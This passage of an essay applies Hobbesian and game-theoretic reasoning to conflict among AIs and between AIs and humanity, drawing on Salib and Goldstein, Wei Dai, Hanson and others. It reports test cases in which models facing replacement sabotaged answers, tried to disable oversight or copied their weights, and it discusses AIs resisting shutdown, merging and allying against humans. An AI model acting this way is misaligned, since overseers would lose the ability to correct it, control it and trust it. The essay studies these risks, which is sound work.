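| Readable code | Nobody can trust the other side to perform second | An agent can show in advance what it will do |
| Merging | Peace needs a power over separate parties | The parties stop being separate |
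| Fast growth | People stay roughly equal | The balance of power can shift suddenly |

### Copies as a coalition

Hobbes's weak agents have to find allies, trust them and agree on how to divide the winnings. An agent that can copy itself may avoid these problems if it has enough computing power to run the copies. In the earlier example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, seven copies of the weakest agent would have more power than the other three agents combined. If the copies shared a goal, they would have no reason to purge one another after winning.

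*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes copies with identical goals as a single decision-maker, provided they can coordinate. But identical code doesn't guarantee identical goals. Two copies that each want the most money in their own account, for example, are rivals. Current models can behave like rivals when their prompts give them separate interests. The agents that robbed one another in *Artificial Leviathan* all ran on the same model, and so did those in the Emergence World town with the most crime.

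### Backups and the fear of death

Backups weaken the Hobbesian trap, since an agent whose operator can restore it has less to fear from a surprise attack. They also make punishment less effective, because a sovereign can't easily deter an agent by threatening to delete one copy.

For an agent with a goal, the nearest equivalent of death is anything that permanently stops it from pursuing that goal, such as deleting every copy of the agent or retraining it to pursue a different goal. Salib and Goldstein cite two sets of tests in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models responded by putting subtle mistakes in their answers, trying to disable their oversight, or copying what they believed to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server.

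Backups may therefore reduce the fear of small fights but make all-out fights more destructive. If an attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding each of ten copies, it has only a 35% chance of finding them all, so it has reason to attack on a much larger scale. Salib and Goldstein cite an argument that stopping an escaped AI might require shutting down the internet worldwide.

### Reading another agent's code

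Hobbes thought that promises fail because whoever performs first can't know what the other side will do. If agents can read each other's code, they may be able to find out. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both keep the peace, 1 if both attack, and 4 if it attacks alone. Each submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Suppose both submit a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. Both then get 3. If one agent submits anything else, the other attacks it, and it gets at most 1. Peace is therefore an equilibrium without a sovereign, a reputation or a second round. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

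An agent can show others what it will do by revealing its code only if that code is what will run, nobody can change it afterwards, and readers can predict the agent's behaviour from it. Prediction is especially hard with current AI, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than readable rules. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, calls such systems uninterpretable and notes that they can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar settings. An agent could recognise an exact copy of itself without understanding how either of them works, but the copy might have a different prompt or memory.

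Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, expect advanced AIs to overcome this difficulty. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online material for their book on the subject, they suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds or redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy. Humans would be at a disadvantage because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

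Inspection could also prevent wars that start because one side doesn't know how strong the other is. An agent that could prove its strength wouldn't need to risk war to show that it wasn't bluffing. But letting a rival inspect its code might show the rival where to attack.

### Merging instead of making promises

A contract leaves two parties with separate goals, and either may later want to break it. *trade or merge?* (Wei Dai, 2008), a message to an online discussion list, compares AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each lacks some of the other's information. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers and staff serve the owners. Wei Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies.

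In such a merger, two AIs might build a successor whose goal combines theirs and then hand over their resources to it. Suppose they would otherwise fight over a prize of 100, with fighting values of 45 and 25. They could build a successor that spends 60 on A's goal and 40 on B's. (Simply telling it to maximise a weighted sum of the two goals might not work. If each goal benefits equally from every unit spent on it, the successor will spend everything on the goal with the larger weight.)

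The successor could also draw lots and spend the whole prize on one goal. A lottery failed in the earlier bargaining example because the loser could still gain by fighting, but after a merger there is no separate loser to fight. For the same reason, a merger could avert a preventive war if it happens before the balance of power shifts.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai concluded that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai also concluded that some safety measures could put an AI at a disadvantage, because an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, and might lose out to AIs that merge freely.

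Merging requires an AI to know its own goals, state them precisely and check that the successor has them. Salib and Goldstein point out that nobody knows how to check what goals an existing system has. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, assumes that superintelligent AIs will solve this problem for themselves. It acknowledges that each AI might still try to sabotage the successor, and suggests that cryptography could help prevent this. Merging may solve the problem of enforcing a bargain, but the AIs would still have to reach one, and each would have reason to misstate its goals to get better terms.

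### Whether AI law would protect humans

If AIs remain separate, they may need laws among themselves, and the economist Robin Hanson hopes the same laws would protect people. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares preparing for advanced robots to choosing a country to move to. A newcomer should care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they trade, obey the law and respect other people's property. In his view, while robots are about as capable as humans, both sides gain by trading under a common law. Once robots are far more capable, humans will resemble retired people who live off what they own instead of working. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that humans already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with people unlike themselves.

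Hanson's argument assumes that AIs will need law and that they can't easily leave humans out of it. If AIs merged as Wei Dai describes, they wouldn't need law. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the second assumption, arguing that two AIs can respect each other's property without respecting anyone else's, just as a farmer can take a hen's eggs without getting a reputation as a thief. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and expect that its human inhabitants would end up with nearly all the real power. Hadfield and Weingast's model supports this objection, since humans could do little to help enforce the AIs' rules.

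*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post about Hanson's argument, describes in economic terms when a powerful AI would be tempted to steal. At first glance, the AI should take someone's property if its value, minus the cost of taking it, is greater than the value of what the owner would produce with it. Suppose the property is worth 100, taking it costs 10, and the AI could get 30 by trading with the owner. The AI would gain 90 by stealing. But if the theft also weakened a legal order and the AI lost security worth 80 as a result, it would gain only 10, less than it would get by trading.

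Hanson's argument depends on how large that loss of security is. It could be large if AIs grow at different speeds, because an older AI that helps rob humans because they are weak may fear that newer AIs will do the same to it. It would be close to zero if all the AIs trusted one another to rob only humans.

### War between AIs and humanity

Goldstein asks whether AIs and humanity would go to war even if both sides behaved rationally. He considers AIs that have goals that conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. The argument applies equally to one powerful AI, a swarm of copies or a company of AIs, so the AIs wouldn't need a government of their own.

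He starts from Fearon's bargaining model. If war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40% on average from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40%.

Goldstein thinks the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about their chances of winning. Test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and the two sides may interpret the same evidence differently. In the example, they can still settle if each expects to win 60% of the time, because each then wants at least 48%. If each expects to win 70% of the time, each wants at least 56%, and no split satisfies both. Humans who were certain of victory would demand 80%, and an AI would accept the remaining 20% only if it put its own chance of winning at 25% or less.

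Fast growth creates a commitment problem as well. AI capabilities improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and could improve faster once AIs do AI research. Humans who expect to become weaker have a motive for preventive war, and AIs that foresee this have a motive to strike first. Some compromises would also shift power, since accepting an off-switch immediately weakens an AI and permission to improve itself makes it stronger.

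Once a war has started, both sides might still want to limit it. Goldstein models this as a stag hunt in which each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies find limits using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Many of these limits work because both sides have something similar to protect, but AIs may have no civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

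Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting their growth, and giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that humans and AIs have a border to respect. Some of his proposals conflict. An AI state might make it easier for AIs to act together, but he also suggests making this harder by giving them varied designs and loyalties to existing countries.

The assumption of roughly equal power is harder to defend. Goldstein accepts that the model doesn't apply to AIs vastly stronger than humans, because they would lose so little by fighting. If AI improves as quickly as he assumes in his argument about power shifts, the period in which both sides have reason to bargain may be short.

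### Contract and property rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes such a conflict more likely. An AI belongs to its developer, which can shut it down or retrain it and has reason to do so whenever another system would serve the developer better. A capable AI with different goals has reason to resist, and governments would probably take the developer's side. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma between AIs and humanity. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

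They argue that threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has little more to lose. A right against arbitrary deletion would be fragile. In their example, this right guarantees an AI a payoff of 1,500 even when humans exploit it. The AI obeys because mutual attack would give it only 1,000. But if exploitation left it with less than 1,000, it would attack, and humans could always withdraw the right later.

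They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies can. Courts could enforce small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a cure for a disease, but not a treaty against extermination, because a breach might leave nobody to sue. In Filan's podcast interview *44* (2025), Salib explained that the two sides can trade every day but can fight an all-out war only once.

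Suppose trade gives each side an extra 300 per period and the discount factor is 0.9. Lasting trade is then worth 3,000 to each side. This raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000, which is more than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack, and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, and in this example each side will keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting the rights would help here too, by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

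The incentive resembles that of Thompson's patient AI, which spares people because it can keep collecting from them. Like Thompson, Salib uses comparative advantage to argue that trade stays worthwhile for very capable AIs. His example is a tax lawyer who charges $2,000 an hour. Doing her own taxes would take her half an hour and cost her $1,000 in lost fees, so she gains by paying a slower preparer $300 to do them.

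Filan replied that human wages might fall below what people need to live on, and that explaining a task to a human might use more of an AI's resources than doing the task alone. If both sides foresaw a date after which trade would no longer be profitable, they would expect war then, and each would have reason to attack sooner. Salib accepted these points. The proposal therefore works only if neither side foresees a definite end to profitable trade in the near future.

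Rights could also help AIs become strong enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny them rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private. An AI that broke rules against gaining power would face a penalty based on how useful the breach was to it, not on the immediate harm. Humans could also keep a way to cripple advanced chip production, which might hurt AIs more than people.

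Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights would at worst delay a war, because they assume that war with moderately powerful AIs is practically certain without rights. They acknowledge that the starting point could be a stag hunt or a game of chicken instead. If peace were possible without rights, letting AIs accumulate wealth might cause a war that humans could have avoided, or make humans lose one they could have won.

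Courts pose another difficulty because they would judge disputes between humans and AIs while belonging to the human side. Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts already enforce contracts for foreign companies and for immigrants who can't vote. Governments also avoid taxing these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, since that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. AIs could expect the same restraint only while trading with them remained valuable.

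### Why aligned AIs might fight each other

The conflicts in the previous two sections arise because AIs have goals that people didn't intend. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how AI could cause severe suffering, also worry about conflict between AIs that do what their developers want. Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that successfully aligning each AI with its intended goals wouldn't sufficiently address this risk. If two hostile governments each had a perfectly aligned AI, the AIs would take opposite sides in the governments' dispute.

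Two AIs acting for different governments might fight even when both governments would prefer a settlement. Suppose the dispute is over a prize worth 100, and each government tells its AI to demand at least 60 to look tough. If both AIs make their demands irrevocable before learning of the other's, no split can satisfy both. They then fight, although neither has disobeyed. Binding commitments help agents keep promises, but they can also lock agents into incompatible threats.

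Torges thinks developers can't safely leave this problem to the AIs and are better placed to solve it themselves. One plausible reason is that developers can agree on bargaining rules before their systems make any commitments, and before anyone knows whose system will be stronger. They could build separate systems designed to avoid costly conflict, or a single joint system. Torges considers a joint system better for the world but sees weak reasons for developers to prefer separate ones. Either choice requires rival developers to cooperate, so they may face much the same commitment problem as their AIs.

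In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues describe three ways groups of AIs can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to. Better ways to communicate or make commitments can reduce miscoordination and conflict but make collusion more likely, as Tewolde and colleagues warned about their own mechanisms.

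### One dominant AI or many

Many of these arguments assume that several AIs will have similar power. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a "hard call" whether this will happen. One AI might make a breakthrough and dominate its rivals before they can respond, or several might merge.

A single winner is more likely when the leading AI has a long head start, when attacks are quick to prepare, or when defences are slow to build. Suppose the first powerful AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack that would disable any undefended rival. A second AI appears 20 days after the first and needs 15 days to build a defence, so it finishes on day 35, five days too late. If it had appeared ten days after the first, it would have finished on day 25, and both would have survived.

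Having many AIs might be safer for humans because it spreads the risk that alignment fails. If each AI had a 10% chance of sharing human goals, people would have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler if a single AI won, while a group of 100 would include about ten friendly AIs on average. But AIs built by similar methods may all turn out friendly or all hostile. Even ten friendly AIs might lose to a coalition of the other 90, and people could die in the fighting.

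*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that such a coalition is likely even if its members distrust one another. It compares humans to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, so each can offer the other a better deal than the tribe can, and they divide its land. One reader replied that AIs whose goals partly overlap with human goals could also form a coalition, with humanity as the natural party to unite around. The coalition theory described earlier allows either outcome, depending on who is strong enough to win and who can trust their partners afterwards.

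A single dominant AI would have no equal to fight, but people would have no protection against it, just as Hobbes's subjects have none against their sovereign. If the AI served its owner faithfully, the owner would be the sovereign.

### The legal position of present agents

Salib and Goldstein write that, as of 2026, AI systems have no legal rights or duties, however capable they are. They are property that their owners may copy, modify or destroy. An AI can't sue someone who breaks a promise to it. When one company's agent deals with another's, any lawsuit is between the companies.

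Most deployed agents are not in a state of nature with one another, because their owners can usually stop them and courts can hold the owners to their agreements. Salib and Goldstein use the term for the relation between AIs and humans because the law doesn't protect AIs, but they acknowledge that it isn't literally a state of nature, since governments exist.

The analogy fits best when agents with different owners meet and no common enforcer can act. The owners may live in countries that don't enforce each other's judgments, or one of them may be impossible to identify. A court may also be too slow or too expensive for the amount at stake. Filan gave the human example of a phone stolen in Britain, where returning to pursue the matter would have cost more than the phone. Agents that make thousands of small deals a day could often face the same problem.

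Filan suggested that reputation might be enough for small trades. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot in the economy, but thought it works best among people who deal with one another repeatedly, and less well between strangers when no law backs it up. Consistent with this, Tewolde and colleagues found that their agents cooperated far more under enforced contracts than with changing partners whose records they could see.
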